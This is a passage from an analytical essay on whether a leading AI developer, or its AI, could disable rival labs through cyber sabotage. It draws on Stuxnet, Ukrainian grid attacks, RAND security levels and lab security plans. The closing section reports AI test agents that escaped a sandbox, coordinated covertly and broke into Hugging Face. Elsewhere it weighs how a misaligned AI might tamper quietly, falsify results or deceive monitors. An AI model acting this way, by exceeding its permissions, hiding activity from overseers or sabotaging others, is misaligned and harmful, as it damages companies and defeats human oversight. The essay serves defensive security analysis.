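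An AI developer might do better than Aramco by restoring its training computers first and leaving its office systems for later. But it might do worse if its training computers shared a network with its offices, because Aramco kept pumping oil only by having its production systems on separate networks. Aramco was also rich. Kubecka said that it flew representatives to factories in Southeast Asia and bought 50,000 hard drives at once, paying extra to get ahead of other customers, and thought an attack of that size would have bankrupted a smaller company.

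Attackers still use this kind of malware. Antoniuk reported in *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (2026) that a Russia-linked spying group broke into a Ukrainian grain company in July 2025. According to researchers at the security firm ESET, the group probably passed its access to Sandworm, a unit that Western agencies link to Russian military intelligence, and Sandworm wiped the company's data in September. The two months between the break-in and the damage are about as long as the delay the leader needs in the example.

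### How much time did Stuxnet cost Iran?

Stuxnet is the best-known case of a cyberattack that destroyed machinery in a state's strategic program. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes it as mainly the work of the United States and Israel, who wanted to weaken Iran's nuclear program without bombing it. The malware changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz until some of them broke. The operators were shown sensor readings recorded weeks earlier, so the plant looked normal and its managers blamed the breakages on human error.

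Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond pointed out in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that centrifuges often break, but that this was more than usual and Stuxnet could explain it. The plant had about 9,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), so the attack may have destroyed about one in nine.

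Losing 1,000 of its 9,000 centrifuges to the Stuxnet cyberattack may have delayed Iran only briefly. If all 9,000 had otherwise been running and the 1,000 had stood idle for six months, the lost output would equal about three weeks' work by the whole plant. Iran also had replacements ready. Daily Alert, a news digest, reported that hundreds of new machines arrived even though international sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment.

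Experts disagree about how much the attack achieved:

- Albright's institute called the effect significant. It thought that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.
- The political scientist Jon Lindsay, who published a study of Stuxnet in 2013, thought it had caused at best "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". The Cato Institute, which quotes him, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.
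- Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, found that Iran's rate of production had stayed steady.
- Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went further. She judged the 2009 version of Stuxnet neither very effective nor well timed, and thought that Iran may even have benefited from it in the end.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. An attack can delay a plant's expansion without lowering its output, because the plant replaces its losses with machines meant for the expansion. An AI developer could similarly move chips from new projects to its main training run. Its next model might then arrive on time, and the damage would show up only in the model after that.

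Stuxnet is imperfect evidence about what a leading AI project could do. The attackers tried to stay hidden, which limited how much they could break at once, so a less cautious attacker might have destroyed more. But Stuxnet's targets were centrifuges, delicate machines that can be destroyed by changing their speed. Most of what an AI developer owns is easier to copy and harder to break.

### Damage that nobody notices

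A hidden fault sets a developer back further the longer it lasts, so a rival might prefer quiet sabotage to an attack that erases everything at once. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine insiders tampering with weights, training data or chip factories, and hackers degrading the training process so that the finished AI performs disappointingly. They compare this with Stuxnet.

The closest real case at an AI company involved an insider. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, accused a former intern surnamed Tian of tampering with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024. It dismissed Tian in August. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and said the interference had affected a research project but no official projects or other business. Fortune (2024) described Chinese social media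 posts that put the damage as high as $10 million. Even on the most alarming account, the tampering set back some of the work at one large company, and the person responsible already had access to its computers.

Sabotage that has to pass for bad luck, like Sable's, adds up slowly. If an intruder slowed the follower's research by 10 percent without anyone noticing, the follower would lose little more than a month over the first year of the example, about half the delay the leader needs. A larger slowdown would add up faster but give the engineers more reason to look for a cause. The intruder's best hope would be a fault that barely affects the early stages of training but ruins the result, because the developer might then discover it only after paying for the whole run.

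Quiet sabotage can also mislead the researchers, which erasing files can't do. In 2026, Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* described malware that was active in 2005, probably in Iran. When a program simulating a nuclear explosion neared the start of the chain reaction, the malware replaced the real figures for the pressure inside the uranium core with false ones, so that the engineers would think the pressure was too low.

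Malware that falsified experimental results could make AI researchers abandon a good method. Backups wouldn't help, since they would contain the same false results. Even after finding the malware, the researchers would have to decide which past experiments to trust and repeat the rest, which might take longer than restoring a deleted model. But researchers read about each other's methods and can see what rival models do, so they might wonder why something that works elsewhere keeps failing for them.

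A cyberattack can also do harm by making the victim suspect its own staff. During the troubles at Natanz, Iran temporarily shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired nuclear scientists. An AI project that blames its staff for a bad training run may drive away people whom a hacker could not have removed directly.

### The subversive trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers a general reason why cyberattacks often disappoint the people who order them. He is a security researcher at ETH Zürich, and he argues that three desirable things pull against one another in any such operation:

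- Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity is how severely it affects each target and how many targets it affects.
- Control is how well the attackers command the target's systems and the effects they cause through them.

A hacker secretly exploits flaws in systems that somebody else built. Finding those flaws and learning how the systems behave takes time, so a hurried attacker makes mistakes. A bigger effect requires access to more machines or more sensitive ones, which raises the chance that someone will notice. The victim can then delete the malware and repair the flaw. Working carefully reduces these risks but takes longer. Maschmeyer concludes that attackers can maximize at most two of speed, size of effect and control, and that gains in one usually mean losses in the others.

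He tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. He expected the trade-offs to be weaker there than elsewhere, because the hackers were among the best in the world and many Ukrainian factories used Russian technology. The pattern is clearest in four of the five.

| Target | Preparation | Effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted its computers days before a vote | Staff restored service from backups within 20 hours |
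| Power companies in western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout for 230,000 people | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout in part of the city | Power back within 75 minutes |
| Ukrainian businesses, 2017 ("NotPetya") | 6 months | Destroyed data on a huge scale | Lasting losses, including outside Ukraine |

The two attacks on Ukraine's power grid are the most discouraging for anyone hoping to disable a rival. In the first, the hackers spent 19 months preparing a blackout that lasted six hours, and workers ended it by switching to manual control. In the Kyiv attack, the hackers used malware that could in theory have caused lasting physical damage, but they entered network addresses in the wrong order, so the equipment couldn't interpret the commands. NotPetya did much more harm and, according to Maschmeyer, had a measurable effect on Ukraine's economy.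 It did so because the malware spread by itself, which also meant that the attackers couldn't control it and it hit companies they hadn't meant to hit.

A far more capable AI would avoid some of these difficulties. In the 2015 attack, the hackers took five months after their first break-in to reach the control systems, and another 14 months to learn how to operate them. An AI that learned a thousand times as fast could learn this in about ten hours. It would also be less likely to get the addresses wrong. Unlike the Russian hackers, a leading AI developer could also rehearse on its own data centers, which are much like its rivals'.

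Faster preparation wouldn't have made the 2015 blackout longer, because the workers would still have switched to manual control. To cause a longer disruption, the AI would have to use the time it saved to study how the victim would recover, and find a way to stop that too. This may be possible when recovery runs through connected computers, but it is much harder when the victim can restore its systems from a hard drive kept in a locked cupboard.

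Maschmeyer's trade-offs apply when other things are equal, so they don't limit what a more skilled attacker can achieve. A superintelligence might be faster, more destructive and more precise than any human hacker and still have to trade these off against one another. He accepts that attackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky can escape the trilemma, in what he calls "unicorn" scenarios. An AI could have the skill, but it would need to be that lucky against each rival. It would also face defenders whose own AI was only a month or so behind it.

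Jason Healey, a specialist in cyber conflict, argued in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that the trilemma describes real difficulties but misses much of what cyber operations might do. As Aanonsen summarizes his case, one operation can hit many systems, and repeated operations can add up. Healey also suggested that cyberattacks have looked modest partly because states haven't been willing to take bigger risks, though someone trying to take over the world presumably would be.

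In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer argued that cyber operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the attacker's goal is. That fits the leader in the example, which has to act by about month 7 or 10, can't risk failing, and would like the damage to be permanent. Healey is probably right that past attacks understate what a reckless attacker could do, and NotPetya is evidence for this. But recklessness mostly increases an attack's scale, whereas the leader needs every close rival to stay disabled for months.

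### Attacking again and again

If one attack doesn't delay a rival enough, the leader could attack again. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attackers can replace defeated tools much faster than a navy can replace a submarine, and that AI may make this even faster. Some preparations would remain slow, though. Attackers may need accounts and false identities that look established, and companies that rent out servers can check their customers' identities.

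Victims also learn from attacks, and may end up with permanently better defenses. In 2016 the Ukrainian grid operator restored power after 75 minutes, partly because it had learned from the six-hour blackout of the year before. By Kubecka's account, Aramco finished its recovery with a newly secured network and a larger security team.

The total delay from repeated attacks therefore depends on whether the attacker improves faster than the victim. Suppose the first attack delays the victim by 30 days and each later one by half as much as the one before. The total then stays below 60 days however many times the leader attacks, just short of what the leader needs in the example. If each delay is instead 80 percent as long as the one before, the total can approach 150 days, and the third attack takes it past 60 (30 + 24 + 19.2). A leader whose AI was improving every week might manage that, but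 it would have to fit all three attacks into a few months, against a rival that might respond to the first by disconnecting its training computers from outside networks. Roughly the same kind of isolation kept some military labs out of Sable's reach.

### Several rivals at once

The leader also has to hold back every rival that is close enough to matter. In the twelve-month example, a rival one month behind has to lose more than two months, and a rival two months behind has to lose more than one. The leader can ignore any rival more than three months behind. The leader would have the most work when many developers are within a few weeks of one another, as they seem to be now.

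Missing one rival could undo the effort. If the leader crippled four developers but overlooked a fifth, their researchers and investors could move to the fifth, which might end up stronger than any of the four had been.

Attacking every rival at once would help the leader, because the victims would all need replacement equipment at the same time. Kubecka said that Aramco's purchase of hard drives temporarily halted supplies to other buyers, after floods in Thailand had already made drives scarce. Chips for training AI come from far fewer factories than hard drives did. If several developers lost their chips in the same week, most would have to wait for replacements, and even the richest might not get enough.

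Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and no cyberattack could find and delete them all. A company that had lost every file could start again from the best public model, provided it still had chips. If that model were five months behind, the company would lose about five months. In the example, this delay would still be enough for the leader, so public models wouldn't necessarily save the victims. But they would make it nearly impossible to end the competition for good by deleting files, since a new competitor could start from the same public model.

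The leader uses much of the same infrastructure as its rivals. Several developers may rent computers from the same cloud company, buy chips made in the same factories and draw power from the same grid. An attack on any of these could also harm the leader, and self-spreading malware like NotPetya might spread to it by accident. A leader that was a few months from superintelligence and already owned all the chips it needed might accept the loss of a chip factory, because the loss would mainly hurt rivals that still had to expand. A leader that expected to need a new data center first would be destroying its own supply of chips.

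## Could frontier AI companies withstand such an attack?

How much harm a cyberattack does to an AI developer depends on what the intruder can reach and how soon somebody notices. Security specialists try to protect three things: confidentiality, which means that only authorized people can read or copy something; integrity, which means that nobody has altered it without permission; and availability, which means that its owner can use it when needed.

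Stealing model weights harms only their secrecy. The attack on Saudi Aramco harmed availability, because the company couldn't use its computers. Sable's most successful attack on Galvanic harmed integrity, because it left the company with a working model that was different from the one it had trained. Disabling a rival requires damaging integrity or availability, but most AI security policy is about theft.

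Defenses against theft often work against sabotage too, since both require access to a company's systems. But some precautions against theft do nothing to stop sabotage, and a few make it easier.

### The RAND scale

The usual measure of an AI company's security is a five-level scale that RAND, an American research organization, published in 2024. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. They defined each security level (SL) by the kind of attacker it should stop.

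| Level | Attacker it should resist | Some of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password, access records, backups |
| SL2 | Professionals who make only a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Narrow access to weights, an insider threat program, two independent layers of defense |
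| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much the attacker cares about the target. RAND thinks the top states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A developer on the verge of superintelligence would presumably be the target of one of that handful.

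In 2024, RAND's researchers thought that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts they consulted mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

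The researchers also studied only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They called integrity and availability important but left them to others, and they excluded tampering with training data because a thief is unlikely to need it. A company could therefore reach SL4 and still not know how long it would take to recover from sabotage.

Some of RAND's measures would help against a saboteur too, but others wouldn't.

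| Measure | Against theft | Against sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt software updates, fewer accounts with access | Helps | Helps |
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Helps a great deal | Hardly helps |
| Fewer copies of the weights | Helps | Makes it easier to destroy them all |
| Encryption keys that nobody can recover | Helps | Losing the keys means losing the weights |
| Regular comparison with a known good version | Helps somewhat | Helps a great deal |
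| Spare copies kept offline | Gives thieves another target | Helps a great deal |

Limits on outgoing data make a model's weights harder to steal but not harder to erase. At ten megabits a second, Sable's eight terabytes of weights would take 74 days to copy out, and the company would have that long to notice. An intruder who only wants to erase the weights doesn't have to send them anywhere.

RAND's top level also gives security strong priority over availability. For example, if something breaks on the isolated network, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to find the fault. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is theft, but if it is losing two months to a competitor, a company might prefer a few more copies of its weights and a few more ways to repair its systems.

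### A standard that covers sabotage

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range of attacks in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants to give AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They aim to protect secrecy, integrity and availability together, and they expect states to have strong incentives to acquire advanced AI "or prevent rivals from doing so". They also want to protect what goes into a model, because an attacker could poison the training data.

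They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. To keep such an attacker out, they would put all development, training and internal use of the most advanced models on an air-gapped network. Machines that handle the weights would sit in more isolated enclaves within that network, each in a single building, and would run only code the company had tested and approved.

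Much of this doesn't exist yet. Today's AI chips lack some security features the draft requires, and chip makers need years to develop new ones. Nobody has a reliable way to detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centers against a state. If not, a company might have to carry data between sites on encrypted drives, which could make it impossible to train one model at several sites. Training that way is one way to survive the loss of a data center, so here too a defense against theft may leave the company more exposed to destruction.

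Even this draft makes protection against sabotage partly optional. Its rules for buildings depend on whether a company wants to guard only against theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage, theft of research ideas and AIs that act on their own. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI as a separate kind of insider threat that could sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. They expect defenses against states to cover much of that threat, but the first version contains no measures specific to it.

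### What the companies have promised

In *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, a speaker said that companies don't publicly state their security levels on the RAND scale. The speaker added that some researchers still kept weights on their own machines and laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upward.

In Anthropic's published plans, commitments have moved from preventing theft toward preventing sabotage. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security part as keeping weights from "being illicitly obtained". Anthropic later claimed that the same measures give a high degree of protection against most attackers who try to steal weights, which may not include the attackers that matter here.

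By 2026 Anthropic had widened its aims. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every developer whose AI can automate AI research have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. This security should prevent unauthorized changes to models as well as theft, and its controls should hold even against the developer's own chief executive. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if others don't, because it thinks the world could become less safe if a careful company stopped while others went on. Once its own AI can automate AI research, it plans to fund ambitious security research, keep full records of its AI development and use AI to search those records for threats.

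As an exception to that recommendation, Anthropic suggests that developers who accept a credible, industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. This makes sense for theft, since a developer that follows the rules has less reason to steal. But it would be dangerous if the leading developer's AI were misaligned, because its AI might attack the others even if the company followed every rule. No such regime exists yet, so for now Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should prepare for attacks from competitors.

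Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out concrete goals for the company's security work, which is meant to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to make its systems, including those that train its models, much harder to compromise. It thinks AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the main hardening project could finish a few months too late. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious and publicly grades its progress, but they aren't binding commitments.

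In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of a training run, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. His two main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

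Six weeks is more than two-thirds of the delay that an attacker with a one-month lead would need to inflict in the twelve-month example. The comparison is loose because only pretraining was delayed. Still, a company that takes security seriously may impose on itself part of the delay that a saboteur would cause. Amodei's stated concern was also the weights, so theft was still the main worry.

For the other frontier developers, the evidence is more indirect. OpenAI published its first framework for handling dangerous capabilities in 2023, but RAND researchers found in 2024 that such frameworks, including Anthropic's, did not yet contain concrete security plans. Contributors to the SL5 draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind, and several people from Anthropic. The list is unfinished and identifies nobody as working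 for Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer. Contributing doesn't commit an employer to meeting the standard, and companies missing from the list may still be careful about security.

Chinese developers that publish their model weights don't have to protect those weights from theft or destruction. But their next models, data centers and experiment records are as exposed as other developers'.

Outsiders have begun to look inside some of these companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that the company now works with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's. He also proposes laws on five subjects: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of progress. Security isn't one of the five, though audits could cover it.

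### Breaches on the record

Most publicly recorded incidents are thefts or leaks. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. Its sources describe a Meta language model that leaked in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral that leaked in 2024. Neither company lost its own copy, so neither leak would have helped someone who wanted to stop either company's work.

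The parent companies of AI developers have had break-ins too. RAND lists Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign in which intruders tricked employees and gained access to the trade secrets of Google and other American companies. Wired reported in 2010 that the hackers had been able to alter source code, so they could have done more than steal, and anyone who quietly altered Google's code might have been hard to catch. A criminal group also stole source code from Microsoft in 2022.

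AI companies also have to guard against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns that use networks of fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu copied the cyber capabilities of leading American models this way. Anthropic estimates that new defenses have cut the data such campaigns collect by 90 to 99 percent.

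If those defenses hold, leads may grow longer, which would make it easier to attack rivals. Followers would also lose a source of the hacking skill they need to find their own security flaws before the leader does.

The clearest case of tampering is still the one at ByteDance in 2024, which the company blamed on an intern who already had access. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports another internal incident, in which OpenAI's own models misbehaved on its servers for two months in 2026, mostly unnoticed, and moved through its network. A company that can miss that could also miss a careful intruder from outside, although its staff may have watched for outsiders more closely than for their own models.

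None of these intruders destroyed a frontier developer's models. This is only slightly reassuring, because few attackers have had a reason to, and a spy wants the target to keep producing secrets. RAND's researchers add that the public sees only part of what happens, because national security experts told them that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The record is probably more complete for destruction than for espionage or quiet tampering, since a data center that suddenly stopped working would be hard to hide.

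In 2026 AI companies tightened their defenses after models broke into outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the changes but told Fortune that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing".

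ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also reports that Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts that can reach its weights or customer data. This helps against sabotage as well as theft, since somebody could misuse any account with access. Blocking outgoing traffic mostly helps against theft, though it also makes it harder for an outsider to direct malware already inside the company's systems.

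### Which attackers the plans have in mind

The RAND levels describe human organizations, from hobbyists to intelligence agencies. An AI with the skill and resources of one of those groups could still fit on the scale, and many of the same defenses would work against it. But the scale is of little use for assessing an attacker that could run a top-priority operation against every rival at once.

Anthropic's policy covers AI attackers, mainly its own models. It recommends that developers limit what AI systems can do inside the company, review the code those systems write, and show that the systems can't carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. Anthropic's plan to monitor all its AI development covers "insiders (both human and AI)". These measures would help against an outside AI that had taken over an employee's account, because its actions would look like an insider's. They would help less if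 the intruder could also deceive the AI that reads the monitoring records.

Commitments to recover quickly from destruction are much rarer than commitments to keep intruders out. RAND mentions backups and incident response at its lowest security levels, but as ordinary good practice for any organization. Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues set a maximum time for getting a model or data center running again. For this argument, a maximum recovery time would be more useful than a security level, since a company that could always recover within a week would be almost impossible to disable by hacking alone.

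### What helps the defender

A frontier developer has some of the world's best tools for finding flaws, and it can see its own source code, which an intruder usually can't. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses the hacking skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview for defense. Anthropic also built an automated system that tries to get past the filters meant to keep people from using its models for biological weapons. In 24 comparisons with the best human entry in a competition, the system won 23 and tied one, taking one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. Finding weaknesses faster than outsiders do would also help protect a computer network, though the system was tested only on filters.

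Isolated networks would help even more. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within the next one or two years. But by October it had prototyped its main research work under extreme security, including preparations for an air gap, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It spent most of the effort measuring how much the isolation would reduce productivity, and postponed the matching physical security.

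Isolation should become easier as developers keep more of their best models to themselves. RAND's researchers assumed that a model had to be online because customers use it. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research inside the company, which doesn't require a connection to customers. The developer that gains most from isolation may therefore also find it easiest to isolate its models.

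Timing could still be a problem. The SL5 Task Force hopes that a company that has prepared for years could switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. In the twelve-month example with a one-month lead, the attack has to begin between about month 7 and month 10, so the follower would have to make that decision between month 1 and month 4. At that point its own AI would not yet be dangerous, and perhaps nobody would be sure that a takeoff had begun.

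Offline backups don't require such foresight, and they work against any attacker who can't physically reach them, however skilled. The company should keep copies from several dates, though, because an intruder may already have altered the latest one.

Know-how is also hard to destroy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to the methods that make AI systems better, and again treats unauthorized disclosure as the danger. It describes these insights as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and says some can leak in a brief conversation. This makes them hard to keep secret, but it also means that nobody could erase them all.

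Governments could help protect AI projects in ways that companies can't. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program to protect American AI from theft, malicious modification and sabotage, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough at SL5 and suggest that companies may need access to government vetting. But a government that helped secure every AI project would also know a great deal about how to get into them, and RAND's researchers warn that a company has a much harder time defending itself if its own country's intelligence services might act against it.

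### What helps the attacker

Developers introduce new flaws as they write new code, so the SL5 draft lets only tested and approved code run near the weights. Researchers used to trying many ideas a day would find this rule painful, and a company in a close race would be tempted to relax it.

AI has also sped up attacks. In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), Anthropic warns that AI is changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. According to a July post on the computer security blog Educated Guesswork (2026), attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time. That judgment is about software in general. Frontier developers are better able to defend themselves than a hospital or a small business, but they depend on a lot of software written by others.

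Shared suppliers make it easier for an attacker to stop several rivals at once. Developers share chip makers and cloud companies, and they may also share outside testing firms. ITPro reported that one such firm, the Israeli startup Irregular, was involved in the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

People with legitimate access are another weakness. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that a company can't protect its weights unless it cuts the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Allowing very few people near the weights reduces the number of potential traitors, but it also leaves fewer people who know the system well and might notice if sabotage made it behave oddly.

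Security also slows research. If isolation slowed a developer's work by 10 percent, the developer would lose more than a month each year, about the size of the gaps between the top developers. Each company therefore has reason to wait for its competitors to isolate themselves first. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the same problem between countries. Underground data centers or training spread over many sites might survive sabotage, but the time and money they take could let a rival catch up. Some writers even oppose SL5 because they think weaker security helps states deter one another.

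Delaney also points out that an attacker might benefit just by claiming to have planted malicious code in a rival's training run. The rival would have to wonder whether it could trust its model with anything important. Checking a large model for hidden changes is difficult, and a company that found none might not be sure it had looked in the right place. Good records of every change to the training system would help it recognize a false claim, which is a reason for the kind of monitoring Anthropic plans.

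### A small lead and a large one

RAND's independent layers of defense help explain why the attacker's lead matters so much. Suppose an intruder has the same chance of getting past each layer, and getting past one does not change the chance of getting past the next.

| Chance of passing each layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 6 percent | 0.4 percent |
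| 90 percent | 81 percent | 66 percent | 43 percent |
| 99 percent | 98 percent | 96 percent | 92 percent |

Each extra layer of defense helps a lot against an attacker who is only a little better than the defenders, and eight layers would stop almost every attempt, but even eight hardly help against an attacker who almost always gets through each one. Real layers aren't fully independent, so the figures for a weaker attacker are probably too optimistic about the defense. An attacker can also try more than once. An operation with a 10 percent chance of success has a 65 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

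An attacker that is a month or two ahead would face defenders with an AI nearly as good as its own. It could probably get into parts of a competitor's network, since criminals and spies with far weaker tools have got into Google and Microsoft. It would have much more trouble reaching the training systems, backups and records at every competing company before anyone reacted. A developer with SL3 or SL4 security and good offline copies would most likely lose days or weeks. Quiet tampering is the greater danger with so short a lead, because it needs to succeed only once and backups may preserve the damage.

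The assumption that top-priority operations are rare could fail if the attacker is far ahead. The SL5 draft describes a team of 1,000 experts working for two years, which is 2,000 years of labor. An AI project with the equivalent of 20,000 such experts could do that work in about five weeks, and one with 100,000 could do it against five rivals in the same time. Some steps, such as recruiting an insider or waiting for a company to install a tampered part, wouldn't speed up in proportion. But no frontier developer has built its defenses for such an attacker, and the SL5 draft, the most demanding plan described here, aims only to make its level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029.

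Even then, an AI that works only through networks would have to keep breaking into whatever the company rebuilt from its offline copies, or use people, robots or weapons to reach what isn't connected. A company that noticed the first attack could also move its work to computers it had never connected to the old network, if it could find enough.

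## What do the AI break-ins of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, though nobody had told them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own models had also broken into real companies during tests. None of these models was trying to stop a competitor. The cases are still relevant to the six-step argument because they show AIs attacking companies with real defenses, whereas people planned and ran Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine.

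### The test and the way out of it

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each model ran as an agent, working on its task alone with tools such as a command line. To pass, an agent had to fetch a "flag", secret data that proves it has broken into the target program. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It kept the agents in sandboxes, sealed-off computers without direct internet access, but they could all reach one internal service that they used to install software.

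Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly that month. The other, which did most of the work, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

Persistence caused trouble because some of the tasks seem to have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

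The agents weren't supposed to discuss anything. But in May, during training, an agent that couldn't get a file left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the agents came to use the service as a message board. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert that a monitoring tool sent on June 27. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and decided they didn't have to stop it.

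On July 4 the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI took it offline the next day, closed the holes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The managers handling incidents still didn't realize how much the agents were communicating. A day later, agents were on the internet again, this time through a flaw nobody had known about.

### Four and a half days

| Date | What happened |
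|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| July 9 | They take over a program on an outside cloud service and use it as a base |
| July 10 | They find 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset |
| July 11 | They run their first commands on Hugging Face's production computers |
| July 12 | They have administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems |
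| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to strange activity on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity with the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The usual figures for the attack, four days and 17,000 actions, are roughly right. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over just under four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, added up the daily totals and got 17,613.

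Not all of the actions took place inside Hugging Face. The agents did not enter its production systems until July 11, and about 12,700 of the actions date from then on, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The count also omits some activity, because Hugging Face reconstructed it from the logs of one outside computer that the agents used as their base.

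OpenAI found that the agents went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator access across several groups of computers in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 machines that process datasets and copied four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. One agent proposed a change to the company's private source code, but the change never reached production. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and that they hadn't tampered with any public models or datasets.

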